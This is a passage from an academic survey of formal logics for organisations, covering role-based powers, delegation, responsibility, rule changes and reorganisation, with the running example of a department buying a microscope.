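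The drawback is that permission and power become the same thing. If the university forbids a head to place orders in July, the head is not permitted to speak for it, so under the axiom a July order is no longer the university's. The case in the third row of the table above therefore cannot occur. This does little harm in access control, where a computer can ignore anybody without permission, but the distinction matters to a supplier who has already shipped a microscope.

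Dinesh and colleagues also acknowledge that their logic covers only one reading of a requirement to forbid something. If a mother is required to forbid her child to play near the road, she meets the requirement in their logic by saying that the child may not play there. The requirement could also mean that she must keep the child away from the road, and then telling the child not to play there is not enough. They leave that reading to logics of action.

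## Formal models of organisations

In an organisation, duties, permissions and powers belong to a role, or position, and pass to whoever holds it. When a head of department retires, for example, the next head can sign orders, must answer for the budget and can give work to the administrator, even though the new head and the administrator have made no arrangement. Models of organisations therefore state their rules for roles and record separately who holds which role.

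### Three relations between roles

An organisation chart usually has one kind of line, running from superiors to subordinates. In *Organizational Structure and Responsibility*, Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum argue that organisations have at least three structures, which need not coincide. Each is a relation between roles, and each makes one kind of action effective:

- **Power** makes delegation effective. If the holder of one role delegates a task to the holder of another, the second person has a duty to do it.
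- **Coordination** makes informing effective. If one person tells another something that they have checked, the other then knows it. Someone who has checked a fact and knows it also has a duty to pass it on.
- **Control** makes monitoring effective. If one person checks on another's task and finds that it has failed, the first person has a duty to do the task.

The formulas use dynamic logic, in which [i:α]A means that A holds after every performance of action α by agent i. Unlike Jones and Sergot's ExA, [i:α]A names the action and can be true even if i never performs it, which suits a statement of what would happen if somebody gave an order. Writing rea(i, r) for "i holds role r", the rule for power is:

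(Power(r, s) ∧ rea(i, r) ∧ rea(j, s)) → [i:delegate(j, A)]O(j:achieve(A))

Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum refer to Jones and Sergot and to Castelfranchi and Falcone for fuller definitions of power and delegation, but use only a little of each. As with institutional power, an act creates a duty because of the performer's position, but the formula does not mention the institution or the counts-as rule that confers the power. Their delegation resembles Castelfranchi and Falcone's strong delegation, except that the second person need not agree. The rule also puts no limit on A, so a head with power over the administrator could oblige him to wash the head's car.

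### Who answers for the missing quotations

Suppose that Ruth is head of department, Omar is the administrator, Lena is his assistant and Piet is the technician. The department's plan for buying a microscope assigns three tasks to roles, and the semicolons put them in order:

technician:achieve(S) ; administrator:achieve(Q) ; head:achieve(F)

S stands for "the specification is settled", Q for "three quotations are on file" and F for "the order form is signed". The plan assigns no task to the assistant's role. The administrator has power over the assistant, the technician has a coordination link to the administrator, and the head controls the administrator. Piet settles the specification and tells Omar, who orders Lena to get the quotations. Lena does nothing, and the suppliers' offers expire on Friday.

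Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum write DQ for the "untoward event" that Q has become impossible or less likely, an idea they adapted from Conte and Paolucci's notion of harm. They then define several kinds of responsibility:

| Kind of responsibility | What an agent must meet | Who meets it here |
|---|---|---|
| Task-based | Holds a role to which the plan gives Q | Omar |
| Causal | Does or omits something after which DQ always holds, when DQ did not hold before | Lena |
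| Causal blame | Is causally responsible and knew what would follow | Lena, if she knew that the offers would expire |
| Social | Has task-based responsibility, and DQ holds | Omar |
| Task-based blame | Has task-based responsibility, knows it and is able to do the task | Omar, if he knew that the job was his |
| Failure-based | Holds a role that controls another person's role | Ruth, for Omar |

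The results follow in a few steps:

1. Omar holds the role to which the plan gives Q, so he has task-based responsibility and a duty to achieve Q.
2. His role has power over Lena's, so his order gives her a duty to achieve Q too.
3. She does nothing, and DQ holds as a result. She is causally responsible.
4. Omar still has task-based responsibility and DQ holds, so he is the one who must answer to the organisation.
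5. Ruth controls Omar and knows about his duty, so she has a duty to check on him. If she checks and finds that DQ holds, she has a duty to get the quotations herself.

Lena never acquires task-based responsibility, because it depends on the plan and the plan does not mention her role. Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum therefore hold that nobody can delegate this kind of responsibility. Norman and Reed left open who answers for a failure, but in this theory the original plan determines it.

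If Omar instead keeps the job and Piet settles the specification without telling him, Omar cannot ask for prices because he does not know which lens the department needs. He still has the task and must answer for the failure, but he is not to blame, because he was unable to do it. Piet had a duty to inform him and is causally responsible.

Several definitions need repair. Task-based blame does not require anything to have gone wrong, so Omar would be to blame on Monday, before the offers had expired, just because he knew his job and could do it. Blame should also require DQ. The theory also assumes that if the person with a task does not achieve it, the untoward event follows. Read strictly, this means DQ would hold even if Lena got all three quotations, because Omar did not get them. "Achieve" therefore has to include achieving something through someone else, as Santos and Carmo's operator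 for ensuring a result does.

The condition that DQ did not hold before also gives all the causal responsibility to whoever first reduces the chance of success. In one of the paper's examples, the chairman of an editorial board forgets to tell a member to review some papers, and the member does not review them. Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum say that the member caused the failure without being to blame. But if the chairman's silence had already made the reviews less likely, their definition makes the chairman the cause instead of the member.

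The duty to inform covers only what an agent has checked for itself, which leaves a gap in delegation. Suppose Piet tells Omar which lens is needed, and Omar gives the job to Lena. Omar has no duty to tell her about the lens, because he has only Piet's word for it. Piet has no duty to tell her either, because he has no link to her. Lena could then fail without anybody having broken a duty to inform her.

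A longer version of the theory, published the following year, fixes some of these problems. Delegation works only if the person delegating knows that the task is their own duty, which rules out the car washing. An agent causes a violation only if acting otherwise would have avoided one. An agent is accountable only if they are to blame and had the task in the original plan. Theorems show how each structure affects responsibility. If Lena ignores the order, the power link is enough to make her causally responsible, but not accountable. If somebody with a coordination link to her has told her about the duty, she is also to blame. However, this version assumes that everybody is able to do their tasks, so Omar is no longer excused for lacking the specification.

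### Organisations that act through their members

None of these formulas can express that the university owes the supplier money, because in them only the people who hold roles act or have duties. Carmo, drawing on work with Olga Pacheco, treats the organisation as an agent of its own, which remains the same agent when its members change. It cannot act directly, so somebody must act in its name.

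Carmo adds the role to the action operator. Ea:rA means that a brings about A when acting in role r, and Eo:oA means that organisation o brings about A as itself. A role r represents o for A if the following holds for every agent a:

Ea:rA ⇒s Eo:oA

Jones and Sergot's conditional can be applied to a role instead of a named person, so that in institution s, bringing about A in role r counts as the organisation bringing it about. Duties can also belong to roles. OrA means that every holder of r ought to bring about A in that role. An organisation's statute can then pass its duty to bring about A to the holders of r, with a rule of the form OEo:oA → OrA.

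Let u be the university, M "a microscope is on order" and G "the supplier gets its money". The purchase now has an ending:

1. Ruth, acting as head, brings about M, which counts as the university's ordering a microscope.
2. The university's order creates a duty, OEu:uG, for the university to pay.
3. The statute passes this duty to the role of finance officer, so whoever holds that role must pay.
4. The finance officer pays in that role, which counts as the university's paying.

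Jones and Sergot's derivation ended at the second step, with the university officially obliged to pay but nobody in particular obliged to send the money. Reaching the third step requires moving from "it is official that the university must pay" to "the university must pay". Carmo allows this by identifying some truths with what the legal system recognises. This is convenient when only one legal system matters, but it gives up Jones and Sergot's distinction between what is official and what is true.

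The definition of OrA gives awkward results when a role does not have exactly one holder. If the post of finance officer is vacant, "every holder must pay" is true but binds nobody, so the statute passes on a duty that no one has. If there are two finance officers, each must bring about the payment, and one who leaves it to the other breaks a duty even though the supplier has been paid. A good statute would name a deputy and divide the work, but the logic does not require this.

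The same act can have different effects depending on the role in which an agent performs it. A company's administrator may be allowed to drive the company car on duty but not on holiday, and the company will probably pay for damage from an accident only if he was on duty. An agent who buys a Fiat may be buying it for the organisation or for himself. Further counts-as rules must determine when a direct act is an act in a role. In one of Carmo's examples, a notary who signs legal documents always acts as a notary. In another, whatever the president of an organisation does inside its building might count as the president's act. A stricter rule counts an act as done in a role only if the role's holders are permitted to do it. Under this last rule, a head who ignored a ban on July orders would not have acted as head, and the university would owe nothing. This rule merges power with permission,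 as Dinesh and colleagues' axiom did.

The members' own rules may also differ from the law's. Carmo imagines a group of Mafia killers whose code is that when one of them kills, all of them kill. Under their code the group has killed, but a court may hold only one man guilty. Giving each set of rules its own conditional, ⇒X for the group and ⇒s for the law, keeps the two conclusions separate.

*Autonomy in an organizational context* uses a normative model of this type to explain how organisations can leave their members free. The organisation describes the ideal behaviour of each role-holder and fixes sanctions, but agents can still break the rules. This is regulation in Jones and Sergot's sense, not regimentation. One can use the model to prove who has a duty and whose act the law will attribute to whom. Carmo accepts that the model leaves out time and particular actions, which is a serious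 omission even for acting in a role. For example, a person may have to show a document proving that they own a building before their signature counts as the owner's.

### Following the rules through time

Jones and Sergot's formulas describe a state of affairs, but running an auction or a purchasing system requires knowing who currently has which powers. Artikis and colleagues write specifications that a computer can execute. These are for societies of agents that are built by different people, have conflicting goals, and may break the rules by accident or on purpose. Each specification describes the whole society from outside and requires no access to the agents' internal states.

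One of the languages used for this is the event calculus, a logic for working out what is true at each time from a list of events. A fact begins to hold when some event starts it and continues until another event ends it, so nobody has to write down everything that stays the same. Powers, permissions and duties can all be facts of this sort. For the department, the rules might be:

- An appointment as head starts a power to place orders and a permission to do so.
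- A ban by the dean ends the permission, and lifting the ban restores it.
- A signature starts a duty on the university to pay if the person who signs has the power to order at that moment.
- Payment ends the duty.

Given the events in the first column, a program can fill in the rest:

| Event | Ruth's power to order | Ruth's permission to order | University's duty to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June: Ruth becomes head | yes | yes | no |
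| 20 June: the dean bans orders until August | yes | no | no |
| 5 July: Omar signs an order | yes | no | no |
| 10 July: Ruth signs an order | yes | no | yes |
| 30 July: the university pays | yes | no | no |
| 1 August: the ban ends | yes | yes | no |

Omar's signature changes nothing because he has no power to order. Ruth's signature creates a debt, and since she had no permission, the program can also record a breach and apply a sanction. The distinction between power and permission comes from Jones and Sergot, but rules about what starts and ends each fact have replaced their conditional. An appointment starts the power as a fact that the rule about signatures uses, so it no longer takes three rules for a new head's signature to commit the university. It is also easier to add an exception for duress to the rule about signatures, so that a forced signature starts no duty.

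As written, these simplified rules cover only one institution and treat whatever is official there as true. They do not express that Ruth got somebody else to sign, or why anybody complies. The table covers only one history. To show that no sequence of events could leave the university owing for two microscopes, a program has to search through the other possible histories.

### Rules for changing the rules

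The dean's ban changed Ruth's permission but not the regulations. Organisations also change their regulations, by procedures that the regulations lay down, and a change may affect who can make the next one. *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (King, Dignum and Jonker, 2016) applies Searle's formula to such changes. In a certain context, a vote counts as activating or deactivating a rule. Each rule has a name, and whether it is active is an ordinary fact in the model.

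In the simplest case, Ada and Bertrand form a government. They can change a rule only if both vote for the change and neither is a criminal. They add a rule that anyone found guilty becomes a criminal, and Bertrand is then found guilty. When they both vote to repeal the rule, the vote has no effect because Bertrand is now a criminal. The rule they added has led to the loss of their power to change the rules.

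In King and colleagues' model, a rule operates whenever it is active, which avoids the problem that the vice-chancellor's letter of appointment caused in Jones and Sergot's logic.

Backdated changes are harder, since they alter the past in which people made other changes. King and colleagues therefore keep two timelines. Within one version of the rules, the institution moves from state to state as events occur. Each successful change produces a new version, which replays the whole history under the amended rules. Their example with a monarch and a parliament works as follows:

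1. Parliament passes a rule that whoever builds a fence must paint it white.
2. Somebody builds a fence and acquires a duty to paint it.
3. The monarch cancels the rule from the date on which it began. In the new version, the duty never arose.
4. Parliament removes the monarch's power to cancel rules, from before the decree. In this version the decree had no effect, so the rule stands and the owner must paint the fence after all.

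A change can also undermine itself. Suppose parliament repeals, with effect from the beginning, the rule that lets it repeal rules. If the repeal succeeds, parliament never had the power to make it. King and colleagues therefore accept a history only if it is consistent with the changes made in it. Their procedure builds a history, recalculates it using the changes it contains, and repeats this until the result stops changing. If several histories are acceptable, the procedure selects those in which more changes succeed, starting with the earliest point at which they differ. They prove that at least one acceptable history always exists. In the parliament example, the repeal fails and the institution continues.

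A context can even refer to a change's own consequences. To represent European human rights law, King and colleagues let a backdated change count only if it gives nobody a past duty to pay tax that they did not have before. They then consider a series of changes based loosely on British tax law. The government first exempts partnerships abroad, backdating the exemption, and later taxes them again without changing their past duties. Finally, it votes to replace this last rule with the original one, backdated to the start. Removing the last rule succeeds because it creates no past duties, but restoring the original fails because it would create them, so the country is left with no rule on the subject. Legislators would want the two changes to succeed or fail together, so the specification probably needs a way to link them.

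King and colleagues can express a ban on backdating only by leaving out any rule that permits it. They cannot state an explicit prohibition that overrides other rules, such as the one in the American constitution, though defeasible logic's priorities would help with this. They left a working implementation for later. Their theory covers what makes a change legal but not what makes it wise, so it does not help an organisation decide whether to change.

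### Changing the staff and the structure

That decision is the subject of Dignum and Dignum (2006), in *Towards formal semantics for reorganization*. They list ten things that a formal model of realistic organisations must represent, and build a model in stages that meets most of them:

| Requirement | How the 2006 model meets it |
|---|---|
| What agents can do and actually do, without a list of their possible actions | Operators for control and for bringing about a result |
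| The same for groups | A group controls whatever facts its members control |
| Time | An action leads from one state to the next |
| Limits on what agents can do | Each agent controls only some facts |
| Responsibility for a result | Attempting it, or attempting to make somebody else responsible |
| The organisation's goals and their dependence on its agents | A set of objectives and a structure linking the agents |
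| The connection between structure and activity | If the structure links a to b, a can make b responsible for something |
| Change over time | Operations that add or remove agents, links and objectives |
| Resources and costs | A function giving the cost for a group of reaching a goal |
| Norms and violations | Left to later work |

The operators for bringing something about and for attempting it come from the tradition of Pörn and of Santos, Jones and Carmo. As in Castelfranchi's theory, what an organisation can achieve depends on what its members can do. The test of removing an agent works the same way for organisations as for dependence networks.

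Dignum and Dignum apply the model to the Dutch gas market. A monopolist is responsible for getting gas to consumers and has links to a trader who can buy gas, a shipper who can transport it and a local manager who can control the local flow. If the government removes the monopolist, the other three still have all the abilities needed, but none of them can make another responsible for anything. Dignum and Dignum conclude that the organisation can no longer reach its goal. By their definition of control, however, the three together still control every part of the goal, but no one is responsible for the whole. The reform replaces them with agents who can also create links, that is, make contracts. The local manager can then take the initiative, contract with the trader and the shipper, and look after the local flow itself.

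In the reformed market, at least one of the three is responsible for supplying the gas, but the model does not specify which. Carmo rejected this kind of duty on "some member".

The model can also help an organisation decide whether to reorganise. It should reorganise if the cost of the change plus the cost of reaching its objectives afterwards is no more than the cost of reaching them without the change. For example, a department with no administrator could compare the cost of recruiting one with the cost of having the head enter every order. The comparison depends on accurate figures, and the theory does not explain how to get them.

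Two of the definitions seem too crude. An agent brings about a result only if it contributes to every change that could happen next. By this definition, if it might start to rain, Ruth does not bring about a signed form by signing it, because she does not control the weather. The definition of responsibility makes it too easy to escape. Omar is responsible for the quotations if he will attempt to get them or attempts to make Lena responsible. If he does neither, he is not responsible, although that is when the department would want to hold him responsible. This happens because the model does not meet the tenth requirement. Without duties, it can describe only what agents do about a task, whereas for Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum, Omar has the task because the plan gives it to his role.

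Dignum and Dignum also overlook a possibility in their example. An organisation wants either both p and q, or r. Agent b controls p, agent d controls q, and a and c together control r. Dignum and Dignum remark that the organisation can never reach its goal without b. However, a and c could still bring about r. A program that calculated control from the definitions would have found this alternative, which is a fair argument for formalising such examples.

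### The person and the role

Dignum and Dignum assume that agents have no goals of their own and work towards the organisation's. Castelfranchi's 2009 chapter on organisations starts from the opposite assumption. An organisation, for him, is a way of using the powers of agents who have their own motives, knowledge and relationships. Its roles are standing parts in plans that recur, so the person who fills one need not know the whole plan or negotiate with everybody else each time. This saves effort, but it gives everyone in the organisation two sets of attributes:

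| | Belongs to Omar | Belongs to the administrator's role |
|---|---|---|
| Power | He can tell a good microscope from a bad one | Access to the purchasing system |
| Dependence | He needs a friend's help with spreadsheets | The head's signature on every order |
| Goal | He wants to go home at five | Three quotations on file |
| Belief | He is sure that the invoice is correct | The invoice is unconfirmed until finance has checked it |

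If Omar leaves, his successor inherits the second column but not the first. The formal models mostly describe the second column, so a department that relied on them alone might not foresee that its new administrator would buy bad microscopes. Castelfranchi's distinction, stated in terms of his theory of power-of, dependence and goal adoption, explains how conflicts and abuses of power can arise inside a well-designed structure, but it doesn't include a procedure for calculating who is responsible for what.

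Castelfranchi concludes that designers should leave role-holders considerable freedom, despite the risk, and should allow for "functional violations", in which somebody breaks a rule or departs from a request in a way that serves the organisation. Suppose the rules forbid orders without an order number, the system that issues the numbers is down, and the best offer expires at noon. Omar sends the order anyway. Under a specification like the one for Ruth's July order, this is a breach and the program would apply the sanction, though an experienced head might thank him. None of the formal models in this section represents an agent's reasons for acting, so they would describe this order in the same way as one he sent as a favour to a friend.
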